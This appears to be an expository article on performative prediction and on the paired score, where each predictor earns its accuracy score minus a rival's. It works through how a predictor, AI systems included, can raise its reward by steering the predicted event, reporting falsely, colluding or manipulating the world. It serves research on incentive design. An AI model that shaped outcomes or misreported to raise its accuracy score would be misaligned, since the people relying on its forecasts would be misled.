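# Scoring Predictors Against Each Other: When Shared Influence on the Outcome Cancels

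## How a prediction can change what it predicts

Performative prediction is forecasting in which announcing a forecast changes the chance of the event. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the machine-learning work on the subject, explains that a forecast can bring about what it describes or prevent it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, uses the standard examples of bank runs and traffic jams. Depositors who expect a run withdraw their money and so cause one, while drivers who expect a jam take another road and so prevent it. Sometimes a forecast affects the outcome through a rule that someone else applies. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that gives stem-cell transplant patients a survival chance below 10 per cent. Doctors then withhold a machine that oxygenates the blood outside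 the body, which may lower survival further.

This creates an incentive problem when a predictor, whether a person or an AI system, is rewarded for accuracy. The usual reward rules assume that the predictor cannot affect the outcome. A predictor that can affect it may earn a larger reward by making the event easier to predict than by predicting it well. One proposed remedy is the paired score, which gives each predictor its own accuracy score minus a rival's on the same event. The aim is for any change in predictability to raise or lower both accuracy scores equally, so that it cancels out. Whether this works depends on how the predictions affect the outcome. The case of a single predictor comes first because nothing cancels there.

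### Paying for accuracy

Take an event that either happens (x = 1) or does not (x = 0), and let p be the probability that the predictor reports. The Brier score pays −(p − x)². A report of 0.8 earns −0.04 if the event happens and −0.64 if it does not, and the best possible score is 0. If the true probability is q, the expected score is the average of the two payments, weighted by q and 1 − q:

expected score = −q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p² = −p² + 2pq − q

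Adding and subtracting q² splits this into two parts:

expected score = −(p − q)² − q(1 − q)

The squared gap (p − q)² is the divergence, the amount the predictor loses because its report p differs from the true probability q. The remainder, −q(1 − q), is the predictability term, and p does not appear in it. This term equals −0.25 for a fair coin, −0.09 for an event with probability 0.9 (or 0.1), and 0 for a certainty.

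As long as q stays put, the predictor can only work on the divergence, and it does best by reporting p = q. A score with this property is called proper, or strictly proper if no other report does equally well. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, show that every proper score splits in the same way. Write G(q) for the expected score of an honest report when the truth is q. Then

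expected score = G(q) − d(p, q)

where the divergence d is never negative and G is a convex function, meaning that its graph sags between any two of its points. For the logarithmic score, which pays the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what actually happened, G is minus the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty.

The problem comes from the convexity of G. A strictly proper score has a strictly convex G, so its value at a middling probability lies below the average of its values at more extreme probabilities on either side. A predictor that could shift q could therefore always get a higher expected score at some more extreme value. Under the Brier score, moving q away from 0.5 raises the expected score equally in either direction, so the predictor would score as well with a bank that is certain to fail as with one that is certain to survive.

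Weather forecasters face a harmless version of this problem, since they cannot choose the weather. Gneiting and Raftery point out that some seasons and places are easier to forecast than others, so a high average score may reflect easy weather rather than a good forecaster, and scores are directly comparable only over the same set of situations.

### Reaction functions and fixed points

To describe a predictor that can choose, let the reaction function f(p) be the true probability of the event once the prediction p is public. The term goes back to 1954, when Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, like Herbert Simon that same year, asked whether a social scientist could ever make a correct public prediction, given that people would respond to it. A prediction that is still correct after it is announced is a fixed point of f, so f(p) = p.

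Both 1954 papers showed that a fixed point exists under the mild condition that f is continuous. The graph of a continuous f runs from the left edge of the unit square to the right edge without a break, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere. If f has a jump, there may be no fixed point. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give the example of a government that imposes social distancing exactly when the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases exceeds one half. In their stylised version, distancing always works and its absence always leads to many cases, so every forecast is wrong.

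The reaction slope is how much the true probability changes per unit change in the prediction. It is positive when predictions tend to fulfil themselves and negative when they tend to defeat themselves. If the slope's absolute value stays below 1 everywhere, there is exactly one fixed point. Steeper slopes can produce several.

Two reaction functions will serve as running examples. The first, LINEAR, is

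f(p) = 0.4 + 0.75(p − 0.4)

Its slope is 0.75 and its only fixed point is 0.4, so the actual value differs from 0.4 by three quarters as much as the reported value does.

The second function, TIPPING, is flat at 0.1 for every report up to 0.4, rises in a straight line to 0.9 at p = 0.7, and stays at 0.9 for higher reports. It could describe a bank whose depositors ignore mild warnings and panic at strong ones. The rising stretch has slope 8/3, and the function has three fixed points, at 0.1, 0.58 and 0.9. The middle one is unstable. If the predictor reports 0.57, the true probability becomes about 0.55. Reporting that value gives about 0.51, the next report gives about 0.39, and then the probability settles at 0.1.

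Having several fixed points is a problem even for a predictor that never misreports. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) imagines a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, when announcing 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would each make that number true. By picking one, the predictor makes a decision about her company that her question gave it no basis for making. Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to exploit whatever rule selects the number.

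### A single predictor on LINEAR

Suppose that a lone predictor knows the reaction function and wants the highest expected Brier score. Knowing f is a strong assumption (it includes knowing how far people will believe the announcement), but it is the natural one for asking what a score rewards. On LINEAR, its options look like this:

| Report p | True probability f(p) | Loss from divergence | Predictability term | Expected score |
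|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | −0.0100 | −0.0900 | −0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | −0.0025 | −0.1875 | −0.19 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0 | −0.2400 | −0.24 |
| 0.7 | 0.625 | −0.0056 | −0.2344 | −0.24 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −0.0225 | −0.1275 | −0.15 |

The honest report of 0.4 has an expected score of −0.24. Reporting 0 lowers the true probability to 0.1 and has an expected score of −0.10, the best available. The best report is therefore neither honest nor self-consistent, because the predictor says the event cannot happen while knowing that it will happen one time in ten. A reader who saw "0" would learn neither the 0.4 that an accurate announcement would have sustained nor the 0.1 that this one brings about. The honest report is also close to the worst one, since the expected score for a report p is 0.5p² − 0.55p − 0.1, which has its minimum of about −0.251 at p = 0.55.

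Even a small departure from honesty can raise the predictor's expected score. Suppose the predictor lowers its report from 0.4 to 0.39. The true probability then falls to 0.3925, so the report is off by 0.0025, and the divergence penalty is the square of that, about 0.000006. The predictability term improves by about 0.0016, roughly 250 times as much. Near a fixed point, the penalty grows with the square of the departure from honesty, while the gain from steering the outcome grows in proportion to the departure. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) proves that under a linear reaction like this one, and for any strictly proper score that treats yes and no alike, the honest report is never even a local optimum unless it is 0.5.

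Chan also considers fining the predictor for misreporting, with an expected fine that grows with the distance from the honest answer. This reduces the misreporting but doesn't eliminate it. On LINEAR, where the honest answer is 0.4, an expected fine of twice the squared distance from 0.4 moves the best report from 0 to 0.35. Whoever sets the fine also needs some way of knowing the honest answer, and if they have one, they may not need the predictor.

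On LINEAR, the problem is that the predictor chooses its report and the true probability together. Suppose instead that it took the current true probability as given, reported it, watched the true probability change, and reported again. Starting from 0, it would report 0.1, then 0.175, then 0.231, approaching 0.4. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) expresses the same idea as a game in which one player picks p to match a number q, and a second player picks q to match f(p). An equilibrium is a set of choices (in the cases to come, a set of reports) from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. The equilibria of this game are exactly the fixed points of f. For a single predictor under an ordinary score, the equilibrium is the report with the highest expected score, which on LINEAR is 0.

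### How wrong the best report can be

Oesterheld and colleagues show that the problem extends beyond LINEAR. For any strictly proper score and any fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, there is a reaction function with slope below 1 that has this point as its only fixed point, but for which some other report scores higher. Misreporting can therefore improve the score even when the world dampens the prediction's influence. They also prove that, for a reaction function drawn at random from a broad family of smooth functions, with probability one no report strictly between 0 and 1 is both self-consistent and best. Such a report can be both only if the reaction function or the predictability term is flat at the fixed point.

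TIPPING is built to be such an exception. Its reaction is flat around 0.1 and around 0.9, so a small misreport near either value doesn't change the outcome's probability, and the best reports are these two fixed points, each scoring −0.09. The predictor is perfectly accurate, but it never reports 0.58, which is also a fixed point but scores only −0.2436. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under a strictly proper score, a fixed point that lies between other fixed points is never the best of them. If the upper plateau were at 0.95 instead of 0.9, the predictor would strictly prefer to announce the panic, and its accuracy would not show that it had left the outcome unaffected.

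The size of the error has a ceiling. For the Brier score and a yes-or-no event, it takes one line to derive. When the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1, the derivative of the expected score must be zero there, which gives

p − f(p) = slope × (p − 0.5)

The best report therefore misses the truth by the reaction slope times the report's distance from 0.5. With a slope of 0.25 and the fixed point still at 0.4, the predictor reports 0.35, the truth becomes 0.3875, and the miss is 0.0375. Oesterheld and colleagues prove the corresponding upper bound for reports at the edges and for other scores. Since no report is more than 0.5 away from 0.5, the miss cannot exceed half the slope. They also prove that, in the same setting, the best report is at most slope/(2(1 − slope)) from the fixed point, provided the slope is below 1. For LINEAR, the miss is 0.1 against a bound of 0.375, and the distance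 from the fixed point is 0.4 against a bound of 1.5, which is uninformative because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1.

Oesterheld and colleagues computed the best report for linear reactions across slopes from 0 to 1 and all positions of the fixed point. Up to a slope of 0.5, the worst-case miss reaches the ceiling, which is as high as 0.25. Beyond 0.5, the misses shrink again. The best report on a steep reaction is always 0 or 1, and the steeper the reaction, the closer the event's probability moves to that report. These smaller misses are not good news, because they result from the report's influence on the event. On LINEAR, the report is off by only 0.1 because the announcement has already moved the event's probability from 0.4 to 0.1.

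They then tried events with five possible outcomes, using 948 randomly drawn linear reactions. The straight-line distance between the reported and true probabilities averaged 0.100, with the middle half of cases between 0.042 and 0.138. The reports were 0.152 from the fixed point on average. The position of the fixed point predicted the error somewhat better than the strength of the reaction did, and errors were larger when the fixed point was far from an even spread. These are toy models, and their averages shouldn't be applied to a central bank's inflation forecast. But they suggest that predictions can miss by five or ten percentage points even when the reaction function is not unusual.

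### Whether a better score would help

The maximum error depends on the scoring rule as well as on the world. For a yes-or-no event, switching to the logarithmic score lowers it from about 0.5 times the slope to about 0.22 times the slope, although errors measured in odds remain large when the fixed point is near 0 or 1.

For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the slope has a known limit, then for any tolerance, however small, some proper score keeps the best report within that tolerance of the truth. However, such a score can make accuracy matter far more at some probabilities than at others. With a slope limit of 0.75 and a tolerance of 0.01, their exponential formula makes accuracy near a probability of 2/3 matter about 6,900 times as much as accuracy near 1/2. A human expert would have large sums at stake in one region and tiny sums in the other, and an AI system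 trained on such a score might hardly learn the low-stakes region at all. A different construction would not avoid the problem, because Oesterheld and colleagues also show that every score meeting the tolerance has stakes that vary exponentially as the tolerance shrinks.

With three or more outcomes, even the impractical solution fails. For any limit on the reaction's strength, there is some error that no proper score can rule out, and for weak reactions this error is at least proportional to their strength. The proof uses the fact that a report on two outcomes can only move along a line, while a report on three can also move along a contour on which honest reports would all get the same score. For every proper score, some reaction function turns a move along such a contour into a shift of the true probabilities towards a higher-scoring region.

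Boeken and colleagues drop the limit on the slope and prove that no ordinary proper score always has its highest expected value at a correct forecast, whatever the mechanism that leads from forecast to outcome. (A constant score meets this requirement trivially.) A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose the true probability is 0.1 if the predictor reports exactly 0.2, and 0.5 if it reports anything else. The correct report is 0.5, and its expected score is −0.25. A report of 0.2 is wrong, since the true probability is then 0.1, but its expected score is higher, at −0.01 − 0.09 = −0.10. Any score will fail in this way if a slightly wrong forecast of an easy event scores higher than a perfect forecast of a hard one.

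The theorem concerns a setting that should be easier: predictions are conditional on actions, and the forecast affects which action somebody takes but not what follows from it. A correct forecast always exists in this setting, but ordinary scores still fail to single it out, even when the choice of action is partly random.

A reaction function that responds only to 0.2 is contrived, but one bad case is enough for the theorem. By itself, the theorem leaves open the possibility that ordinary scores work in nearly every case that matters. The result of Oesterheld and colleagues on randomly drawn reactions mostly rules this out, because failure is typical there. The two papers also do not conflict over yes-or-no events, because one allows a small error and limits the slope, while the other does neither.

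Both results concern scores that depend only on the forecast and a single outcome. If the predictability term causes the problem, the obvious fix is to remove it and score the predictor on divergence alone. Boeken and colleagues show that this works wherever a correct forecast exists. But the divergence is hard to measure, because a single outcome, a 0 or a 1, doesn't show how uncertain the event was. Their estimate needs at least two outcomes that arose under the same forecast, which is feasible for a hospital model applied to many similar patients. For events that happen only once, such as an election, they mention a zero-sum competition among several forecasters as an alternative.

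## Scoring each predictor by its own score minus its rival's

The paired score is a zero-sum competition of this kind, and it removes the predictability term without anyone having to measure it. Suppose the first predictor reports p1 = 0.8, the second reports p2 = 0.6, and the event happens. Their Brier scores are −0.04 and −0.16, so their paired scores are +0.12 and −0.12. If the event does not happen, their Brier scores are −0.64 and −0.36, so their paired scores are −0.28 and +0.28. With n predictors, each receives its own score minus the average of the other n − 1 scores. These paired scores always sum to zero, so paying them out as money requires no outside funding.

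### From betting pools to predictions that move the outcome

The rule comes from decision analysis. In *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, Kilgour and Gerchak (2004) wanted to pay several forecasters of one event in a way that rewards the better ones. They required the scheme to be anonymous (payments depend on the reports, not on who made them), neutral (in the usual sense that swapping the labels "yes" and "no" changes no payment) and truthful (each forecaster expects the highest payment from an honest report). They solved this by paying each forecaster their own score minus the average score of all the others. They intended the scheme for bets among many parties and for surveys with a fixed budget.

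If a forecaster can affect neither the others' reports nor the outcome, subtracting their scores from its own leaves its incentive to be honest intact. Their scores depend only on those two things, so the forecaster can't change the amount subtracted. It can only raise its own expected score, and because the scoring rule is proper, it does that by reporting honestly.

Some presentations, such as *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (Chun and Shachter, 2012), subtract the average score of all forecasters, including the one being paid. This multiplies every payment by (n − 1)/n and does not change the incentives.

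Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008) prove in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting* that, among rules with smooth payments, this rule is the only one that is anonymous, truthful and "normal" and whose payments always sum to zero. A rule is normal if, when a forecaster raises its own expected payment by changing its report, nobody else's expected payment rises.

Lambert and colleagues also let forecasters choose how much to stake. A forecaster's profit is then its stake times the gap between its score and the stake-weighted average score. Suppose the forecasters who reported 0.8 and 0.6 stake 1 and 3, and the event happens. Lambert and colleagues add 1 to the Brier score to keep it between 0 and 1, so the scores are 0.96 and 0.84 and their weighted average is 0.87. The first forecaster gains 1 × 0.09 = 0.09 and the second loses 3 × 0.03 = 0.09. With two forecasters, stakes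 only rescale the paired score. With more forecasters, stakes also determine how much each rival counts in the average. A forecaster that splits its stake between two accounts with the same report earns the same total, so it gains nothing by entering under several names.

Given its own beliefs, an honest forecaster never expects to lose money under these rules. But if everyone holds the same belief, everyone expects a gain of exactly zero, so people have no financial reason to join. This is a problem for a betting pool but much less of one for AI systems, which do not have to volunteer for training.

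Versions of the rule are now used for language models. In *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026) have each model attach a stake to its prediction, then use the stakes as weights in a combined forecast. Under the 2008 rule, a model's best stake is the maximum if its expected score is above the pool's and zero if it is below, so the stake is close to a yes-or-no signal and works poorly as a weight. Luo and colleagues subtract a baseline built only from the other models' reports and stakes, and add a penalty that grows with the square of the stake. The best stake is then proportional to the model's expected advantage. In their tests on question-answering and forecasting benchmarks, the combined forecasts were about as good as those from centrally trained weights.

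This method is vulnerable to collusion when forecasters disagree, as Chun and Shachter show. Lambert and colleagues state that a group of forecasters, like a single one, maximises its total payment only by reporting honestly, but this holds only if the members share a belief. Suppose that two of three forecasters believe 0.2 and 0.8. If both report 0.5 instead, their Brier scores add up to −0.5 rather than −0.68, whether or not the event happens. After the subtraction, the pair gains 0.09 at the third forecaster's expense. If there are only two predictors, they cannot gain jointly in this way, because their payments always sum to zero.

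All of this work keeps the usual assumption that forecasts don't affect the event, which McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956, as Boeken and colleagues note. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) applies the same formula when predictors can gain by influencing the outcome. Its main theorems concern a decision maker who asks what would follow from each available action and then picks one. Its formula has an optional extra term that can be any function of the other predictors' reports, whereas an earlier version (Hudson, 2024) allowed only a constant. Neither addition changes what a predictor can gain by changing its own report while the others' reports stay fixed.

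The old argument for honesty no longer works once predictions affect the event. A predictor that changes the outcome also changes its rival's score, so it can influence the amount subtracted from its own.

### What cancels and what remains

Let q be the true probability of the event once both predictors have reported. It may depend on p1, on p2, on both or on neither. The two expected Brier scores are

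predictor 1: −(p1 − q)² − q(1 − q)

predictor 2: −(p2 − q)² − q(1 − q)

Both contain the same predictability term, because both predictors face the same event. Subtracting the second line from the first removes it:

expected paired score of predictor 1 = (p2 − q)² − (p1 − q)²

The difference is the rival's divergence minus one's own. G(q) cancels because it appears in both expected scores. This holds for every proper score and however q came about, as long as both expected scores are finite. With n predictors, the difference is the average of the others' divergences minus one's own.

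For the Brier score, the difference of squares factorises:

expected paired score of predictor 1 = (p1 − p2)(2q − p1 − p2)

The second factor is positive when the true probability q is above the midpoint of the two reports. The predictor with the higher report therefore comes out ahead when q is above the midpoint, and the one with the lower report does when q is below it. The difference in scores does not reward a more predictable outcome in itself. With reports of 0.5 and 0.4, a true probability of 0.5 gives the first predictor +0.01, even though a yes-or-no event is hardest to predict at that probability.

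However, the expected paired score still depends on q. With the reports held fixed, predictor 1's expected paired score rises by 2(p1 − p2) per unit increase in q, while the expected score of a lone predictor that reports p rises by 2(p − 0.5). A lone predictor at 0.9 therefore gains 0.8 per unit increase in q, while a predictor at 0.9 whose rival is at 0.88 gains 0.04. Under the paired score, the gain from influencing the event is proportional to the predictors' disagreement, so it is zero when they agree.

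### The halfway condition

Suppose both predictors report a fixed point p, so the true probability is also p and each has an expected score of zero. Now suppose predictor 1 switches to another report while its rival stays at p. By the factorised formula, predictor 1 gains only if the switch moves the true probability more than halfway from p to the new report.

The table shows the case in which both start at 0.4 and predictor 1 moves to 0.5.

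| True probability after the move | Predictor 1's divergence | Rival's divergence | Predictor 1's expected paired score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.0100 | 0 | −0.010 |
| 0.44 | 0.0036 | 0.0016 | −0.002 |
| 0.45 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0 |
| 0.46 | 0.0016 | 0.0036 | +0.002 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.0100 | +0.010 |

In the last row, predictor 1 has made its own prediction come true and its rival's prediction wrong, although the rival's was correct until predictor 1 changed its prediction.

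If the true probability changes linearly with predictor 1's report, the condition is simply that the slope is above one half, whatever the size of the move. This slope measures the response to predictor 1's report while the other report stays fixed. It may differ from the reaction slope of 0.75 in LINEAR, because the public may be responding to both predictions, with only part of the response due to predictor 1's.

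The condition also holds for larger groups and for coalitions. If all the other predictors report p, their average score equals that of a single rival reporting p, so the formula is the same. If two of three predictors move together to a new report and share their winnings, they gain when their joint influence moves the outcome more than halfway to that report, even if neither could move it that far alone.

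The break-even point is exactly halfway between the two reports under the Brier score, but generally not under the logarithmic score. For a move from 0.1 to 0.5, the logarithmic break-even point is about 0.27, so the outcome has to cover only about 42 per cent of the distance, while a move from 0.5 back to 0.1 requires about 58 per cent. As the move gets smaller, the break-even point approaches the midpoint under any smooth, strictly proper score whose divergence grows with the square of a small error.

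### Why small departures from a fixed point gain so little

When predictor 1 changes its report slightly, two things happen. Its accuracy changes at the current true probability, and the true probability itself shifts. Under the Brier score, the rate at which its expected paired score changes is

2(q − p1) + 2(p1 − p2) × slope

where the slope is the response of q to predictor 1's report. The first term rewards moving towards the truth and the second rewards influence. If the two reports coincide, the second term is zero, however strongly the event responds. What remains is 2(q − p), which is zero exactly when the shared report p is a fixed point.

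Every shared fixed point therefore passes the first-order test for an equilibrium. The test also rules out every other shared prediction, provided the event's probability responds continuously to the predictions. For example, if both predictors report 0.4 and the true probability is 0.45, either can gain by raising its report slightly.

For a lone predictor, the corresponding rate is 2(q − p) + 2(p − 0.5) × slope. At a fixed point the first term is zero but the second usually isn't, which is why a lone predictor on LINEAR gained about 0.0015 by lowering its report from 0.4 to 0.39. Suppose predictor 1 makes the same move under the paired score, while its rival stays at 0.4 and the event still responds to predictor 1 with a slope of 0.75. The true probability falls to 0.3925 as before, but predictor 1 gains only 0.00005, about a thirtieth of the lone predictor's gain. With a slope of 0.25,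 the true probability falls to 0.3975, and the same move loses 0.00005.

Those last two numbers are second-order effects. Near a shared fixed point, a step of size d changes the expected paired score by about (2 × slope − 1) × d², so halving the step cuts the gain or loss to a quarter. Only the sign of the change matters for equilibrium. With a slope of 0.75 it is positive, so a predictor gains by moving away and the fixed point is not an equilibrium. A predictor that looks for the best available report will find this gain, even though it is small for small steps. Moving all the way from 0.4 to 1 would earn 0.18 on the same assumptions.

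A shared report can pass the local test and still lose to a large move. TIPPING is flat around its fixed point at 0.1, so any small departure from a shared report of 0.1 loses. But if depositors hear only predictor 1 and it reports 0.7, the probability of a run jumps to 0.9. That is closer to 0.7 than to 0.1, so predictor 1 scores 0.6 more than a rival still reporting 0.1.

### When a shift affects both predictors equally

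Hudson explains that a predictor gains nothing by shifting the distribution of outcomes, because any increase in its score would be "exactly offset by an equivalent score increase to the other agents". This offset is always exact for the predictability term. It is exact for the whole score when the predictors give identical reports, because they then earn the same score whatever the outcome.

When the reports differ, the claim fails, and the two scores can move in opposite directions. Suppose the reports are 0.6 and 0.4, and the true probability rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The event has become slightly more predictable, which adds 0.01 to both expected scores. But the first predictor's report now matches the true probability, while the second's is further from it. Overall, the first predictor's expected score rises by 0.02, the second's falls by 0.02, and the paired score goes from 0 to 0.04.

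Hudson's setting largely avoids this difficulty. The predictors give a separate forecast for each action, and Hudson assumes they all know the truth. Suppose one of them lies about one action to steer the decision maker to another. If both were honest about the action taken, their scored reports still match, so the difference in their scores is still zero and the offset is exact for a shift of any size. When a predictor influences the event directly, the same report both steers the outcome and is scored. The predictor cannot move the outcome without also moving its report away from its rival's, so the offset holds only to first order.

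The assumption that everyone knows the truth matters as well. Two honest predictors with different information will usually report different probabilities, and each then has a stake in the event. If they report 0.6 and 0.4, the first gains 0.4 times any increase in the true probability, whether it causes that increase through its forecast or through a bribe. Oesterheld and colleagues mention earlier work on forecasters who manipulate the world after reporting. The paired score removes the incentive to do so only when the reports agree. Hudson describes differing information as a gap in the theory, but reports that it did not lead to dishonesty in small experiments.

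### Why the rival has to be a good one

Suppose the second predictor always reports 0.5. Its Brier score is −0.25 whether or not the event happens. Subtracting this constant doesn't change predictor 1's incentives, so it behaves as it would alone. On LINEAR, when only predictor 1's report affects the event, its best report is again 0, with an expected paired score of 0.15, compared with 0.01 for the honest report of 0.4.

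This is consistent with the identity. The predictability term cancels, but the remaining terms include the rival's divergence, (0.5 − q)², which equals 0.25 − q(1 − q) and so grows as the event becomes more certain. A rival that always reports one half does badly, relative to the best possible forecast, when the event is nearly certain, so a predictor can beat it by making the event more certain. In this sense a lone predictor under the Brier score is already competing against such a rival, which explains the 0.5 in the formula for its gain from influence.

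A rival that always reports an old base rate r creates the same problem. Predictor 1 gains 2(p1 − r) per unit of upward influence, so it benefits from pushing the event's probability up when its report is above r and down when it is below. The first-order incentive disappears at the honest report only if r equals that report. Whoever chose r would therefore need to know the honest report already, which was also the problem with fining a lone predictor for misreporting. A capable rival supplies that number because it has its own incentive to find it. Market scoring rules, which subtract the score of the previous market price, also depend on how good the subtracted forecast is.

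In the wagering literature, the quality of the baseline matters much less. Luo and colleagues prove that truthful prediction is optimal whichever baseline they subtract, even a constant, as long as it doesn't depend on the model's own report. But their proof assumes that the report cannot change the outcome, since the baseline is itself a score on that outcome.

### Paying for the margin instead of the win

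The payment also has to equal the difference in scores. A prize for the higher score gives very different incentives, even when neither forecaster can affect the event. Suppose both forecasters believe the probability is 0.6 and report it. If one switches to 0.61, it scores better whenever the event happens, so it wins with probability 0.6 instead of tying. Under the difference rule, the same switch loses 0.0001 on average.

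A predictor who is uncertain about the rival's report has a reason to report a more extreme probability. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) studies forecasters who care about beating someone else as well as about their own score, and finds that they should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 1. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski et al., 2021) describes this model as a proper score mixed with a bonus for being the best, where the bonus may be explicit or only felt by the forecaster.

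For example, a forecaster might believe that the event has a probability of 0.6 and that its rival's report is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 0.7. Within that range, raising its own report by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by one percentage point, because the event is more likely than not, and if the event happens, a higher report beats more of the rival's possible reports. If the bonus for winning is 0.1 on the Brier scale, the forecaster's best report is 0.65. If only winning counts, it should report 0.7 or higher. Lichtendahl and Winkler note that such exaggeration can make well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident, though a decision maker who knows about it can correct for it.

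The damage is worse when predictions affect the event. Under the difference rule, a forecaster gains less from influencing the event as the reports converge. When the higher scorer wins a prize, a forecaster whose report is slightly above its rival's wins exactly when the event happens, so every percentage point it adds to the event's probability adds a percentage point to its chance of winning. The incentive to influence the event therefore no longer cancels to first order. A developer who trains two models and keeps whichever scored higher is running a contest like this, even if the score is a difference.

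Prizes for the winner are still common. Witkowski et al. mention legal reasons, since a single prize means a single transaction. According to *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024), choosing the forecaster with the highest total score as the winner remains the most popular rule on forecasting platforms, partly because of a folk belief that the distortion fades when there are many events per forecaster.

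Dividing a pot in proportion to scores also gives forecasters a reason to misreport. Lambert and colleagues consider this rule because it allows large winnings, whereas under theirs nobody can more than double a stake. Take two forecasters with equal stakes who both believe 0.6, and score each report at 1 minus its squared error. If one reports 0.6 honestly, the other's best report is about 0.56. The best report here moves towards 0.5 because extra score raises a forecaster's share most when both scores are low, which happens when the less likely result occurs. The distortion shrinks as the number of players grows and each has less effect on the total. Johnstone (2007), in *The Parimutuel Kelly Probability Scoring Rule*, also gives up properness, in his case for a rule that imitates a betting tournament. Near-honest reporting is an equilibrium under that rule in realistic conditions.

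## When the outcome responds to the average prediction

Whether a predictor can gain by leaving a shared fixed point depends on how far its own report moves the outcome. Suppose the public sees only the mean m of the reports, so that the true probability is f(m). With n predictors, each one's exposure, meaning its share of the total influence on the outcome, is then 1/n.

### A survey that publishes a mean

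The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, part of the US central bank, surveys a panel of economic forecasters every quarter. It asks them for the probability that real GDP (national output adjusted for inflation) will fall in the current quarter and in each of the next four, and it publishes the mean answer for each quarter. In the bank's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), which had 32 participants, the mean was 13.3 per cent for the current quarter and 20.0 per cent for the next. The next-quarter mean is nicknamed the "anxious index", a name that the bank's *The Anxious Index* traces to a 2002 *New York Times* article. The index stood at 32 per cent in February 2001, a month before a recession began.

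If all 32 panellists answered the question, each had an exposure of 1/32. A panellist who had answered 52 per cent instead of 20 would have raised the published mean by one percentage point. The published forecast might well affect the outcome, for instance if firms put off hiring after reading that the risk of a downturn had risen.

According to the Philadelphia Fed's *Frequently Asked Questions*, panellists have about ten days to reply, and the results come out about three days after the deadline, so nobody sees the new mean before answering. The bank releases each panellist's projections under a confidential number, never a name, so readers can see more than the mean. The survey illustrates only the averaging, since the panellists make these projections as part of their jobs and are not paid according to the paired score.

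### Two predictors and one published number

The results for averages that follow come from algebra on the paired score, not from a published theorem, and they assume the Brier score unless another is named. With two predictors, p1 + p2 = 2m. Putting this and q = f(m) into the factorised formula gives

expected paired score of predictor 1 = 2(p1 − p2)(f(m) − m)

The predictor with the higher report scores better if the event's probability is above the published mean, and the one with the lower report scores better if it is below. If the mean is a fixed point, both score zero, however far apart their reports are. For example, reports of 0.1 and 0.7 on LINEAR have a mean of 0.4. Publishing that mean makes the true probability 0.4, so both reports are wrong by 0.3.

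Now let both predictors report a fixed point p*, and let predictor 1 move away while its rival stays. The mean moves half as far as predictor 1 does, so p1 − p* = 2(m − p*), and predictor 1's expected score is

4(m − p*)(f(m) − m)

This is positive only if m lies between p* and f(m), meaning that the outcome overshoots the published mean. This is the halfway condition again, because the published mean is halfway between the two reports. So p* is an equilibrium exactly when no single predictor can move the mean to a value that the outcome overshoots. A single predictor can move the mean no lower than p*/2 and no higher than (1 + p*)/2.

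A predictor that moves its prediction slightly away from p* lowers its score if the reaction slope is below 1, because the true probability then shifts by less than the mean prediction does. If the slope is above 1, the move raises its score. A self-defeating reaction has a negative slope, so a small move always lowers the score.

A continuous reaction function with only one fixed point also passes the full test. Its graph cannot start below the diagonal at 0 or end above it at 1, so if it meets the diagonal only once, at p*, it lies above the diagonal to the left of p* and below it to the right. So f is never on the far side of a reachable mean from p*. The shared fixed point is also the only equilibrium, because in a two-player zero-sum game a strategy from one equilibrium is a best reply to the opponent's strategy in any other, and here every reply to p* except p* itself loses.

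A lone predictor has no such guarantee, as its misreport on LINEAR showed.

### LINEAR: honest reporting whatever the rival does

On LINEAR, f(m) − m = −0.25(m − 0.4). Substituting this into the formula gives

expected paired score of predictor 1 = 0.25(p2 − 0.4)² − 0.25(p1 − 0.4)²

The score separates into a part that depends only on the rival's report and a part that depends only on predictor 1's. Predictor 1 can affect only the second part, which is largest at p1 = 0.4, so 0.4 is its best report whatever the rival does. Reporting 0 instead, as a lone predictor would, lowers its score by 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.04. A direct calculation gives the same result. If predictor 1 reports 0 and the rival reports 0.4, the mean is 0.2 and the true probability is 0.25, so the divergences are 0.0625 and 0.0225, which differ by 0.04.

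For any straight-line reaction, the number 0.25 becomes 1 minus the slope. The predictors' influence therefore changes only the size of the penalty for an error, not which report is best. On LINEAR, the penalty is a quarter of what it would be if the outcome didn't depend on the predictions, which may matter for a system that learns from small differences in score.

A report of 0.4 is honest only if both predictors give it. Suppose the rival reports 0.5 regardless of what predictor 1 does. If predictor 1 reports 0.4, the mean is 0.45 and the true probability is 0.4375, so predictor 1 is off by 0.0375. It could be right by reporting 0.46, since the mean would be 0.48 and f(0.48) = 0.46. But it would then score 0.0016, compared with 0.0025 for reporting 0.4. Giving up a little accuracy lets predictor 1 move the true probability further from its rival's report. This effect is much weaker than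 when only predictor 1's report affects the outcome, where its best report against the same rival is 0.

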